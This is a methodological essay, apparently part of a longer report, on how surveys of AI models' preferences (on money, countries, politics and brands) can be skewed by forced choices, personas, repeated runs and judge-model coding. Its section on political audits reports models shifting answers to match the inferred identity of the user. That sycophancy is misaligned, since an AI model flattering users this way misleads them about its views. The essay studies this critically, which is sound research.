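Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the result depended on the missing neutral option. They asked GPT-4o to compare every pair of the same 11 countries, first on a four-point scale that made it favour one side and then on a five-point scale that added "No preference" in the middle. On the four-point scale, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On the five-point scale, it chose "No preference" in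 every comparison, so all the countries got the same score.

Khan and colleagues conclude that models largely construct such answers in response to the format. Their result makes it hard to say without qualification that GPT-4o values some nationalities above others, since the model consistently declined to rank them when given that option. But they averaged ratings rather than calculating exchange rates, so they did not directly re-test the ten-to-one figure.

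The simplest version of their explanation, in which GPT-4o values all lives equally and uses nationality only to break ties, does not easily account for an exchange rate of ten. Such a model would save two Americans rather than one Japanese person, so the rate would be close to one. To the extent that the fitted curves describe GPT-4o's choices, a rate of ten implies that nationality often outweighed the number of lives.

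Mazeika and colleagues also have a way to detect indifference without a neutral option. When they offered GPT-4o either $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. With $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it chose the car. They infer that GPT-4o expresses indifference by always picking "A", and they count this as a 50–50 split by averaging the two orders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B" in such cases. Both models' answers resemble those of people who pick an option by its position when they can't say "don't know".

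An order effect can mean that a model has no preference, but it can also mean that the model has failed to work out the answer. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose by position even when only one of the two payments could arrive by the deadline. It had a decisive reason to choose that payment but evidently did not use it.

### What a forced choice can reveal

Defenders of forced choices can argue that a neutral answer may hide a leaning. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o might deny favouring one country's people if asked outright, even though its choices show a pattern. This is plausible, because post-training often teaches models to avoid taking sides. The leaning could still matter when a model has to act and can't choose "no preference".

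An experiment by Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reported in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, supports this view. Models made choices for imaginary users, such as between a bright tangerine phone case and a muted grey one for a user who either liked or disliked risk. Changing the user's attitude to risk almost never had much effect on the choice if the prompt gave the user a colour preference, but it often did if the prompt stated that the user had none. Across the main test, which covered several kinds of choice and five open-weight models, the probability of choosing an option moved by more than 15 percentage points in 38% to 76% of these neutral cases, depending on the model. Yet when the researchers asked about the user's preference, the models accurately reported that there was none.

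A neutral statement therefore doesn't guarantee neutral choices. But the leaning in this example came from the user's attitude to risk, which is irrelevant to the colour of a phone case. A forced choice may reveal a real influence on the model's answer that isn't a lasting preference. The experiment also used simulated users, so it is only indirect evidence about what models choose when nobody has assigned them a character.

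In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of a neutral option. They asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, they ranked higher, and allowed the answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends". Depending on the model, these two made up between 48.2% and 100% of the answers, and a forced choice would have counted all of them as preferences.

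The firm answers that remained were more informative. The researchers used them to rank the values and compared that ranking with one based on forced choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the rankings rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 once the model could give neutral answers to the general questions. But when the researchers allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because those models gave too few firm answers for a meaningful ranking.

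A survey can get the benefits of both formats by using them in separate sessions and publishing both results. Suppose that 70% of answers are "no preference", 20% favour X and 10% favour Y, and that X gets 66% when the model has to choose. The forced result suggests that the model leans towards X, but a sponsor who published only the 66% would leave out the larger finding, that most answers express no preference when the model can choose that option.

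Neither study of Bitcoin made that comparison, since both pressed the models for a preference.

### Refusals as answers

Some models don't choose an option even when asked to. Before Spain's general election on 29 November 2026, researchers at the Open University of Catalonia and Science4Insights asked six AI assistants 61 questions in four languages, such as which party handles immigration best. Of the 1,464 answers, 10.2% directly recommended a party, 7.7% matched several parties to the user's priorities, and 82.2% made no recommendation (Catalan News, *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election*, 2026).

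The Socialists received 23.6% of the recommendations, more than any other party, but only 149 of the 1,464 answers recommended a party, and some of those named several. Grok recommended a party in 40.6% of its answers and ChatGPT in 14.3%, so these two assistants produced about 90% of the 149 answers. Recommendations for the Socialists amount to about 4.5% of all answers, which a headline about AI favouring the Socialists could easily leave out.

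Leaving out the refusals would turn a result about two chatbots into a claim about six. Refusals also don't show that a model has no leaning. Víctor Gil, one of the researchers, told the Catalan News Agency that AI companies clearly intend to avoid taking sides so that nobody can accuse them of manipulation. A refusal may therefore reflect a company's policy on elections more than what the model would choose if it had to.

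Such policies can change quickly. In January the same researchers found that ChatGPT recommended a party in more than 43% of its answers. By November that rate had fallen to a third of its January level, while Grok's had risen by about five points. ChatGPT favoured the Socialists much more strongly than Grok did, and Grok recommended the Socialists and the conservative People's Party about equally often. The combined results would therefore have moved away from the Socialists even if neither assistant had changed which parties it favoured. Ferran Lalueza, another of the researchers, said that the People's Party and the far-right party Vox did gain ground in the update, and that Grok's larger role was a significant reason but not the only one.

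## Role and persona instructions

A surveyor can assign a model a role before asking about its preferences. The Bitcoin Policy Institute told the models it surveyed to act as autonomous economic agents, and the models Wu tested ranked Bitcoin near the top when they had a similar role. How much these results reveal about a model depends on how the role changes its answers.

### What a role does to an answer

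During training, a model learns to continue many kinds of text, including interviews with bankers, forum posts by gamblers and novels about thieves. When a prompt assigns a role, the model tends to produce what such a character would plausibly say. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tested this on three open-weight models with 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Sometimes the models answered fully in character. Other times, typically when the role was close to their usual work, they showed some of the role's traits but still called themselves AIs. A model given the role of a lawyer, for example, often said it was a language model that could help with legal questions.

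An answer given in a role therefore usually mixes the model's default tendency with how it understands the role, and sometimes little of the default remains. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) offered models pairs of tasks and used Mazeika and colleagues' method to score how much the models favoured each task. When a model played an evil character, its scores had a correlation of −0.15 with its scores when it had no role, so knowing its usual preferences would have been almost no help in predicting the character's choices.

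A survey that uses only one role can't separate a model's default preference from the effect of the role. Suppose a role adds 3 to the logit of choosing Bitcoin over dollars. A model that chooses Bitcoin 10% of the time without the role will choose it 69% of the time with the role, and a model that starts at 50% will reach 95%. Someone who saw only the results with the role would conclude that both models prefer Bitcoin, although the first strongly favours dollars by default.

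The model's idea of its assigned role may also be inaccurate. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, cite evidence that a model with an assigned identity tends to answer like outsiders describing a group rather than like its members. They suggest this is because people rarely state their own demographics when they write, so most mentions of a group come from others. A model has hardly any real examples of autonomous AI agents with their own savings to learn from, so its idea of that role probably comes from science fiction, crypto writing and speculation about the future.

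### Roles, described users and orders not to hedge

Surveyors can change three parts of a prompt that are easy to confuse, because all of them can appear in the same few lines.

| What the surveyor changes | Invented example | What the answer describes |
|---|---|---|
| The model's role | "You are a retired teacher with some savings" | What the model expects such a character to choose |
| The described user | "I'm a retired teacher. Where should I keep my savings?" | What the model recommends to such a person |
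| Permission to hedge | "Pick one option and add no disclaimers" | Which way the model leans when it is told not to decline |

The Institute gave models a role and told them not to include disclaimers. Academics also tell models not to hedge. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that models sometimes refused to give a forecast or an investment decision when shown a chart, so the researchers told them always to give a concrete number. The researchers did not report how the answers would have differed without that instruction.

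Researchers sometimes also include a goal in the role, which makes the role's own effect hard to measure. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 gambled as a rich, a middle-income or a poor character. The rich character had $10,000 and was told to "preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk". The poor one had $50 and was told to take calculated risks to improve its finances. The poor character's sessions lasted 34 times as long. A model told to take risks should gamble more than one told to avoid them, however much money either has, though the paper correctly points out that the prompt did not specify such an extreme difference. Giving both characters the same goal would have shown what poverty contributed.

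### Experiments on money and risk

Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave two small open-weight models 400 short biographies, half of men and half of women. The models first classified each person's attitude to risk. They then took on that person's role and split $10 between an American share fund and government bonds. Still in that role, they chose between gambles and sure payments. The researchers used these last choices to estimate loss aversion, which is above 1 when a loss weighs more than an equal gain.

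| Task | Llama 3 8B: men | Llama 3 8B: women | OLMo 2 7B: men | OLMo 2 7B: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as risk-loving | 44% | 4% | 66% | 4.5% |
| Dollars put into shares, out of 10 | 6.33 | 5.11 | 7.13 | 6.50 |
| Loss aversion | 0.52 | 0.49 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

The gap between male and female characters is very large in the classification task, modest in the investment task and absent in the gambles. Liu and colleagues conclude that models struggle to apply a persona to complex decisions. The gap may also vary because the model gives an opinion about the person in the classification task, which invites a stereotype, but makes a long series of choices in the gambles. Either way, a sponsor could choose a task that shows a character's gender matters a great deal or one that shows it doesn't matter at all. The effect may not come from gender alone, because another language model wrote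 the biographies and could have given men and women different jobs and hobbies. The paper's example is a 28-year-old engineer interested in day trading, which suggests a taste for risk in a person of either sex.

The language of the prompt can matter even when the role stays the same. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, had GPT-4o and o1-mini play real survey respondents from Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing, using each person's age, gender, education, income and city. The models faced the same lotteries as the people they played. The researchers summarised the choices with a standard formula for the value, or utility, of a payment x:

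U(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r)

The measure of caution, r, is 0 for someone who cares only about the average payout and higher for someone who would give up more of it to avoid risk. The real respondents in Nanjing had an r of 0.130. GPT-4o's was 0.357 when it played them in English and 0.951 in Chinese.

One gamble from the Nanjing survey shows how large that difference is. It offered an even chance of 3.85 or 0.10 units of money, worth 1.98 on average. By the formula, someone with the real respondents' r would swap it for a sure 1.82. With GPT-4o's r, that amount falls to 1.51 with the English prompt and 0.67 with the Chinese prompt, even though the Chinese prompt was a translation of the English one and described the same person.

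The other results varied less with language. GPT-4o's r for Hong Kong rose only from 1.620 to 1.654, both far above the real value of 0.765. In both cities, using Chinese moved both models' answers further from those of the real respondents, most of whom had taken the survey in Chinese. Song and colleagues suggest this is because the models were trained mostly on English. The models are old, but a survey presented as showing what AI prefers worldwide should still test more than one language.

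Bini and colleagues tested whether giving models a role could correct bias. They asked 12 models from 2023 and 2024 a set of 16 questions from psychology. Six were about preferences, such as attitudes to gambles, and ten were about beliefs, such as estimates of probability. An opening sentence told the models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility, the standard economic theory of choice under risk. This raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preferences and 3.3 points on beliefs, though the second result is statistically weaker. Telling models to act as real-world retail investors lowered the share of rational answers on preferences by 3.9 points and had no clear effect on beliefs.

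A role can therefore correct a model's biases, but only slightly. On three questions about gambles, the researchers also gave the model a summary of common human errors and told it to avoid them, and rational answers fell by about 29 points. They attribute the drop to information overload. Another possible explanation is that text about human errors makes similar errors a more likely continuation, even when the model is told to avoid them.

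Roles seem to matter more when a question has no correct answer. Wang and colleagues gave four models eight demographic identities and six occupations, and compared their decisions with those they made without a role. One set of tasks tested whether a model's choices were consistent with one another, and no role made a significant difference in any of 112 comparisons. The other set tested preferences, such as how much money to share with a stranger, and roles made a significant difference in about 100 of 280 comparisons. Occupations changed the decisions in 48.3% of comparisons and demographic identities in 26.3%, perhaps because the occupation prompts also listed the job's tasks. These figures measure how often a role had a detectable effect, not how large the effect was. The question of which form of money is best for savings also has no single correct answer, so a role is likely to matter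 there too.

### When the user has a political identity

Most researchers studying models' political views once assumed that one set of prompts was enough. A well-known early example, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), compared models' answers with American opinion polls and found that the leading models' answers at the time were closer to those of educated liberals than to those of the general public.

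In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) repeated this kind of test on six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and varied who appeared to be asking. Some prompts included a sentence before the question, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," but the question and answer options stayed the same. The results below cover the 500 poll questions that most divide Democrats from Republicans.

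| Who asks | Share of questions on which a model's answers were closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| A university researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of the same model's figure above |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

One sentence about the user turned all six models from mostly Democratic answers to mostly Republican ones. Törnberg and Schimmel explain the asymmetry by what the models assume about an unidentified user. On the 30 most partisan questions, they asked each model which answer the person wanted to hear. The models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time when no identity was stated, 87% when the person was a progressive, and 19% when the person was a conservative. When the researchers asked who was probably asking the questions, 94% of replies named a researcher, a pollster or an academic, often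 because of the multiple-choice format.

The models may instead have read the sentence as a request for a conservative's answer, which would make it closer to assigning a role. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that models with the strongest left lean moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80), whereas a model following its own ideology should resist. This argument is weak because if every model wrote what a conservative would say, they would all end up in about the same place, and those that started further left would have moved further. Answers to the question about what the user wants to hear are better evidence, but they rely on models' reports about themselves. The researchers accept that such reports can differ from what drives an answer, and that some instruction-following probably contributes.

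The user's identity seems to matter less when people ask for advice in their own words. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) used ChatGPT's own features to simulate Republican and Democratic voters, then asked about topics not used to build the profiles. Most of the suggestions overlapped, and the answers about climate change were the most alike, though the answers to Republicans focused more on economic results. *Advising or Convincing?* similarly found that a user's stated preference had little effect on policy advice. The tests differ too much to compare directly, but a shift on a multiple-choice poll may exaggerate how much a model's advice changes between users.

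### How far the comparison with human interviews goes

People also adapt their answers to whoever is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel cite a 1988 paper by Barbara Anderson, Brian Silver and Paul Abramson on how the interviewer's race affected Black Americans' answers about race. The audience also matters in social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good, such as claiming to have voted. A model that infers a liberal academic behind a questionnaire similarly adapts its answers.

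The causes differ, however. A person who lies about voting knows the truth and wants to avoid embarrassment. There is no evidence that a model giving a polite answer to a conservative is withholding a different one. Post-training is the more likely cause, because the people who rate answers tend to favour ones they agree with.

Pollsters can reduce the pressure on people by letting them fill in a form in private, without an interviewer. That would not work with a model, which can infer who wrote even a bare form. Surveyors also have no record to check a model's answers against, as pollsters do for voting. But they can start a new session each time, so they can ask the same model the same question while posing as a Democrat, a Republican and a pensioner.

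Polling has no real equivalent to assigning the model a role. A pollster wouldn't ask a nurse to answer as a hedge fund manager and then report the answer as a nurse's opinion.

### Is the answer without a role the model's own?

A natural response is to leave roles out and treat the model's answers as its own preferences. Wang and colleagues recommend avoiding personas unless the research requires them, just as experimental economists don't recruit only one kind of person without a reason. The default is also fairly steady under small changes. Törnberg and Schimmel tried a student doing homework, a retiree and an "ordinary American" as the user, and the largest shift was less than a tenth of the shift when the user was a conservative Republican. Some preferences also persist when the instructions change. In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) had six models pick elements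 for a story, and the models' strong preference for stylistic elements stayed the same whether the instructions were basic or stressed quality or creativity. That experiment didn't assign the models different personas, though, so it is a milder test than one that does.

Others argue that the default is itself a role. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a user without a system prompt is talking to something like a character in a story that the model is writing. A surveyor who removed the role instructions would therefore still get answers from the role the developer trained.

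Several experiments support this. In *Open Character Training* (2025), different models given the same character training then ranked personality traits very similarly, with an average correlation of 0.87. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained models on stories in which some characters had an odd habit, such as mentioning bees whenever someone told them not to do something. The assistant picked up habits mainly from characters who were helpful and polite like itself. When a system prompt made it sarcastic, sarcastic characters influenced it more.

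Lu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against treating the default assistant as neutral. They measured the models' internal activity in every role and found that the roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the default assistant. Consultants and reviewers were among the most similar to it, and bards and ghosts among the least. The default sat almost at the edge of this range, far from the average of all the characters the model can play.

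Gilg and colleagues looked for a fixed set of preferences beneath all the roles and found no clear sign of one. They did find a pattern of internal activity in the default assistant that tracks how much the model favours a task, and the same pattern helped to predict the evil character's choices. In Gemma 3 27B, amplifying the pattern made the evil character more evil. This suggests that different characters have different preferences but share some of the mechanism that produces them. The evidence is incomplete, because the researchers could not steer choices this way in a larger Qwen model.

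The second position is right that no neutral prompt exists, but the default answer may still be better than others, and may still be the model's own. People's preferences are their own even though they come from an upbringing they didn't choose. We should judge a preference by how well it holds up when the situation changes. Models do seem to differ from people here, because a single sentence in a prompt can replace many of their preferences. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that larger models lean towards the libertarian left when they have no persona, and sensibly treats this as a tendency rather than proof of a stable ideology in every model.

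The default also matters because it is close to what many people use. It isn't identical, since companies add their own system prompts to their products, and long conversations can change it. Lu and colleagues found that models drift away from the assistant character when users press them to reflect on their own nature. A survey that asks a model what it wants "as an AI" may therefore cause some of this drift, although Lu and colleagues did not test survey questions.

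### Which claims need which role

To support a claim about what AI recommends to consumers, a surveyor must ask the questions that consumers ask, in ordinary language and without giving the model a role. The surveyor should use the actual product where possible, with whatever system prompt the company has added, and should vary the user's age, savings, country and politics. A recommendation can go in a headline without conditions only if nearly all of these users receive it. The Institute's survey can't support such a claim, because none of its scenarios involved a person asking for advice.

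Researchers who use a model to make claims about a group's views, such as those of savers in Nanjing, need to give the model a role, but they also need answers from real members of the group. Without the original survey, nobody could have known that GPT-4o's answers in the role of those savers were too cautious in both languages.

The Institute was right to use an agent role, because its claim was about AI agents. But the role has to resemble the instructions that companies give to working agents. A purchasing agent, for example, has an owner, a budget in the owner's currency, a list of approved ways to pay and someone who will check the accounts. The Institute's agent had no stated owner and could hold any kind of money. The results therefore describe how models portray an independent economic actor. They would apply to a company's purchasing agent only if the preference for Bitcoin remained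 when the instructions included an employer who pays its bills in dollars.

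## Repeated runs, coding and what the percentages count

The Bitcoin Policy Institute describes its survey as "9,072 controlled experiments", which consist of nine runs of each combination of 36 models and 28 scenarios. The ninth run usually adds very little information to the first eight. If 48.3% of 9,072 randomly chosen people had picked Bitcoin, the margin of error would be about 1 percentage point either way, but a margin that small requires each answer to add separate information.

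### What a repeated answer is worth

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which Leslie Kish defined for polls that sample people in groups. Neighbours tend to resemble one another, so ten interviews in one street are worth less than ten interviews in ten streets. If n answers fall into clusters of m answers each, they are worth this many independent answers:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

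The denominator is the design effect, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between answers in the same cluster. When ρ is 0, n_eff is the total number of answers, and when ρ is 1, it is the number of clusters, because all the answers in a cluster are identical.

If the nine repeats correlate at ρ = 0.9, an illustrative value, the design effect is 1 + 8 × 0.9 = 8.2, and the 9,072 answers carry about as much information as 1,106 independent ones. The true ρ for these answers is unknown, but 0.9 is not extreme. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) put the same prompts to a small Qwen model twice and found correlations of 0.96 to 0.97, so the two runs carried about as much information as 1.02 independent runs.

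All the models also answered the same 28 scenarios, and a scenario about saving without relying on any institution pushes most of them toward the same answer. If each scenario is a cluster of 324 answers, an illustrative within-scenario correlation (ρ) of 0.3 gives a design effect of 97.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 93 independent answers.

| What counts as a cluster | Illustrative ρ | Effective number of answers | Margin of error on 48.3% |
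|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all answers independent) | 0 | 9,072 | ±1 point |
| Nine repeats by one model of one scenario | 0.9 | 1,106 | ±3 points |
| All 324 answers to one scenario | 0.3 | 93 | ±10 points |

Extra runs can't raise n_eff in the last row above 93.3. As m grows, n_eff approaches the number of clusters divided by ρ, which here is 28 / 0.3. The Institute could double that limit by writing another 28 scenarios.

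With only 93 answers, Bitcoin's 15-point lead over stablecoins has a margin of error of about 18 points, so a different set of scenarios could plausibly have reversed it. The savings result is much more reliable. Although its 2,268 answers are equivalent to only about 23 independent ones, Bitcoin led stablecoins by 72 points, with a margin of error of about 24.

The published results allow a rough check on the value of 0.3. Differences between the four functions of money account for about 14% of the variation in whether an answer was Bitcoin. If the scenarios are a random sample of money questions, ρ is therefore at least 0.14 and the survey is worth at most about 200 independent answers. A defender of the Institute could reply that it fixed the four functions in advance, so chance affects only the differences between scenarios within a function. That would reduce the margin of error, but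 the totals for each function aren't enough to calculate by how much.

Another approach treats the models as the clusters and needs no assumed ρ. The Bitcoin shares that the Bitcoin Policy Institute lists for its 36 models have a standard deviation of 21 points, which gives their average a margin of error of about 7 points. Even this margin is too narrow, because it treats Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, successive versions of one product, as independent.

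The right choice of cluster depends on the claim. The Institute put every question to every model, so it would hardly need a margin of error if it claimed only that these 36 models gave these answers to these 28 questions. It needs one when it makes general claims about "AI models" and money. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites advice to average the answers to each question and calculate the error from those averages. It also reports that the usual corrections need about 50 clusters to work properly. With 11 to 20 models, tests that should give false positives 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time.

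Clustering doesn't always overturn a finding. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how readily Google's Gemini models flatter users, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. Because of clustering, these were equivalent to about 1,716 independent responses, but the main effects all kept their direction.

In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) asked four AI systems with web search to recommend estate agents, car sellers and insurance brokers in several European countries. For the nine questions that had exact translations, the systems named an individual in 36.7% of answers to the English versions and 15.6% to the local-language versions. Each percentage comes from 180 answers, and if those were independent, the gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But after correcting for the small number of questions, Żatuchin found that a gap this large would arise about 7% of the time even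 if language made no difference.

### Why a steady temperature result proves so little

The Institute ran its scenarios at three temperatures to verify "that preferences are robust", and Bitcoin's share hardly changed. But a result can be steady across temperatures and still depend heavily on wording, because temperature affects only the random draw, while a new wording changes the scores on which the draw is based.

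The temperature settings also covered a narrow range. In models that accept them, 0, 0.3 and 0.7 all make the output less varied than a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unadjusted.

*Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of political neutrality, shows that answers can still vary a lot at temperature 0. It used ten differently composed prompts for each topic in each language. Variation among the answers to these prompts made up 86.8% of the total variation at temperature 0 and 87.3% at 0.7. Raising the temperature added almost nothing because most of the variation came from the prompts.

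A model can give the same answer each time a question is repeated, yet change its answer when the prompt is reworded. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten questions from international values surveys to 12 models. With its randomness switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answer in all ten repeats of every question. When they changed the tone and phrasing of the system prompt, 25 of 29 versions moved it away from its most common answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable.

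Repeats are still useful because, as *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns, a researcher who runs each prompt only once can mistake random variation for an effect of the wording. A few runs of each version guard against this. After that, a new wording usually adds more information than another repeat.

### Are stablecoins dollars?

Every percentage in the survey also depends on how the Institute sorted the answers. It counted stablecoins as "digitally-native" money, alongside Bitcoin and apart from fiat. It disclosed this in its press release with the phrase "including dollar-pegged stablecoins". The judge's instructions give USDC, USDT and DAI as examples, and all three track the dollar. Counting every stablecoin or fiat answer as a choice of dollars would change the results considerably.

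| Function | Bitcoin | Stablecoins and fiat combined |
|---|---|---|
| Store of value | 79.1% | 12.8% |
| Unit of account | 47.0% | 45.2% |
| Medium of exchange | 36.0% | 58.3% |
| Settlement | 30.9% | 52.2% |
| All answers | 48.3% | 42.1% |

Bitcoin stays ahead overall, but its lead falls from 15 points to 6. Although no model chose fiat most often, 17 of the 36 chose dollar money more often than Bitcoin under the new coding. The share of classified answers that reject government money falls from 90.8% to 56.4%.

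The case for the Institute's coding is that a stablecoin works very differently from a bank deposit. A private company or software issues it, it moves at any hour, and a program can hold it without a bank's permission. Models often chose stablecoins for these reasons. One published GPT-5.2 answer listed as an advantage of USDC that it doesn't depend on a "single bank corridor" or business hours. Merging the categories would hide models' preference for this technology over bank transfers, which a payments company would want to know about when deciding what to build.

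The case for counting stablecoins and dollars together is that, for the purposes of monetary policy, someone who holds a dollar stablecoin still holds dollars. If the dollar loses 3% of its purchasing power, so does USDC. Some models gave this link as their reason for choosing a stablecoin. OpenAI's o3-mini High, for example, recommended USDC because the peg to the dollar keeps its value stable, and that answer is hard to read as a rejection of the dollar.

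Both arguments are sound because they concern different claims. The Institute's coding supports the claim that models in this role prefer crypto networks to banks, since Bitcoin, stablecoins and other cryptocurrencies together took 85.7% of all answers. It doesn't support the claim that models reject government currencies. A defender of Bitcoin could fairly argue that anyone who groups stablecoins with fiat should also group Bitcoin with other cryptocurrencies, which would then lead by 52.5% to 42.1%.

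The Institute didn't apply the word "digital" consistently. Its judge had to code central bank digital currencies as fiat, although they exist only in digital form, but bonds and gold as digital tokens. GPT-5 Mini recommended short-term US Treasury bills in some answers, and under these rules that counts as choosing digitally native money over fiat. The effect on the totals is small, since tokenised assets made up only 1.1% of answers.

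### Errors by the judge model

Someone also has to check whether the judge model followed the rules. The Bitcoin Policy Institute calls its judge "independent", meaning a separate copy of Claude Haiku 4.5, and reports no human check of the judge's decisions. In the Waterloo study of status quo bias, researchers checked a sample by hand. The Institute's judge also gave a confidence score with every decision, and the Institute could easily have used these scores to find doubtful cases for a person to read.

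Random mistakes would barely change the headline figure. If the judge missed 5% of the Bitcoin answers and wrongly labelled 5% of the others as Bitcoin, a true share of 48.1% would appear as 48.3%. Mistakes in one direction are more serious. If the judge labelled one in ten stablecoin answers as Bitcoin and made no other errors, the true shares would be 44.6% for Bitcoin and 36.9% for stablecoins, and the gap between them would be about half the reported one.

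There is no evidence that the judge made this mistake, but the rules make it possible. The Lightning Network counts as Bitcoin, so an answer that proposed sending dollars over Lightning would fit two categories. Long answers that recommend one asset for urgent payments and another for everything else are also hard to sort.

The Institute's "unclassified" group also mixes refusals with real choices. The judge had to put an answer there if the model gave no clear preference or chose something outside the list, such as credits on a computing platform. Of the 304 answers in this group, 93 came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which was also the judge, so it was often classifying its own answers. Using a different company's model as a second judge would show whether the high number came from Haiku's answers or from its judging.

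Collecting more answers doesn't reduce errors of this kind. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes two sources of error. Some variation shrinks as researchers add questions, wordings and repeats, but the effect of the scoring method stays the same until they try another method. Żatuchin found an example in a simpler, rule-based system for matching names. It couldn't recognise a name that began with an accented capital letter, so one car salesperson whom the AI systems named in 19 answers scored zero every time. Researchers usually check for such faults by reading a random sample of answers. If a person checked 300 of the Institute's answers and found 5% scored wrongly, the overall error rate would probably lie between 2.5% and 7.5%.

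### How the list of models weights the average

An average over 36 models weights each developer by the number of its models in the survey. Anthropic made a third of the models, including several old versions, and its models favoured Bitcoin more than other developers' models did. Other weightings are at least as reasonable.

| Weighting | Bitcoin | Stablecoins | Fiat and bank money |
|---|---|---|---|
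| Every model counts equally (the Institute's choice) | 48.3% | 33.2% | 8.9% |
| Every developer counts equally | 43.8% | 36.9% | 10.0% |
| One leading model from each developer | 45.2% | 35.5% | 12.5% |
| Every model except Anthropic's | 38.4% | 41.3% | 11.3% |

The third row uses Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.2 and MiniMax M2.5. Bitcoin beats stablecoins in three of the four rows, so its lead over them isn't due only to Anthropic's numbers. But stablecoins and fiat together beat Bitcoin under every weighting except the Institute's own.

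None of these averages is correct for all purposes. Someone who wants to know what advice the public receives should weight models by how many people use them, which would give Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest Anthropic model in the survey, almost no weight. Someone interested in how developers' training methods affect attitudes to money should count each developer once. With only six developers, the average of 43.8% would have a margin of error of about 15 points. The count of models that put Bitcoin first has the same weakness as the average. Anthropic made 11 of those 22 models, and 13 of the 24 models from other developers put stablecoins first.

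### Which brand statistics can be trusted

Marketers face the same problems when they pay to find out how often chatbots recommend their products. Rand Fishkin of SparkToro, which sells audience research, doubted that anyone could measure this. Fishkin and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe, a start-up that tracks brands in AI answers, published a test in January 2026. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* reports that 600 volunteers put 12 fixed prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* gives the total as 2,961 runs in November and December. The volunteers pasted in the answers, and the researchers standardised the brand names and compared the lists.

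Repeated runs of a prompt returned the same list of brands less than once in 100 times. In SparkToro's *Office Hours* (2026), Fishkin puts the figure for Google's AI at one in 124 for the same brands in any order and one in 1,429 for the same brands in the same order. The share of answers that named a given brand was much steadier. ChatGPT included City of Hope, a cancer hospital, in 69 of 71 answers about where to get care, though it listed the hospital first in about a third of them. On average, the three most common names for a prompt appeared in 64% of ChatGPT's answers, 68% of Google's and 73% of Claude's.

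These two findings are compatible because exact lists can vary almost every time even when each brand's underlying share is stable. If each of ten brands has a 70% chance of appearing in any answer, independently of the others, two answers agree about a given brand 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²) but agree about all ten only 0.4% of the time.

Fishkin concludes that positions in a list are random and that marketers should ignore them. This is right about a single answer but probably goes too far for many answers combined. If ChatGPT usually lists six hospitals and puts one of them first a third of the time, that hospital comes first twice as often as it would by chance.

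The study also tested wording by asking people how they would look for headphones for a relative who travels. Hardly any two of the 142 prompts were alike, but when Gumshoe ran them all on seven families of models, the brands' shares were similar to those from running one prompt many times. This seems to conflict with the large wording effects in surveys about money. The differences in phrasing probably mostly cancelled out because the shoppers all wanted the same thing and their wording didn't lean in any particular direction, whereas a sponsor's wording applies to every answer and can push them all the same way. When the purpose changed, for example to gaming or podcasting, the recommended brands changed too. Żatuchin cites a study of 288 human-written prompts in which wording did shift how often brands appeared, so the headphone result may not hold for every product.

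Small differences between brands are unreliable. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, measured how often AI search engines cited websites. In one sample of 200 queries about running gear on OpenAI's SearchGPT, Tom's Guide had 9.5% of the citations (plausible range 5.5% to 12.5%) and Runner's World had 6.0% (4% to 8%). The ranges overlap, so it was unclear from that sample which site was ahead. Sielinski found that gaps of less than 5 to 7 points were often noise. Tom's Guide remained the leading source over 25 samples taken ten minutes apart, so repeated sampling helped in this case.

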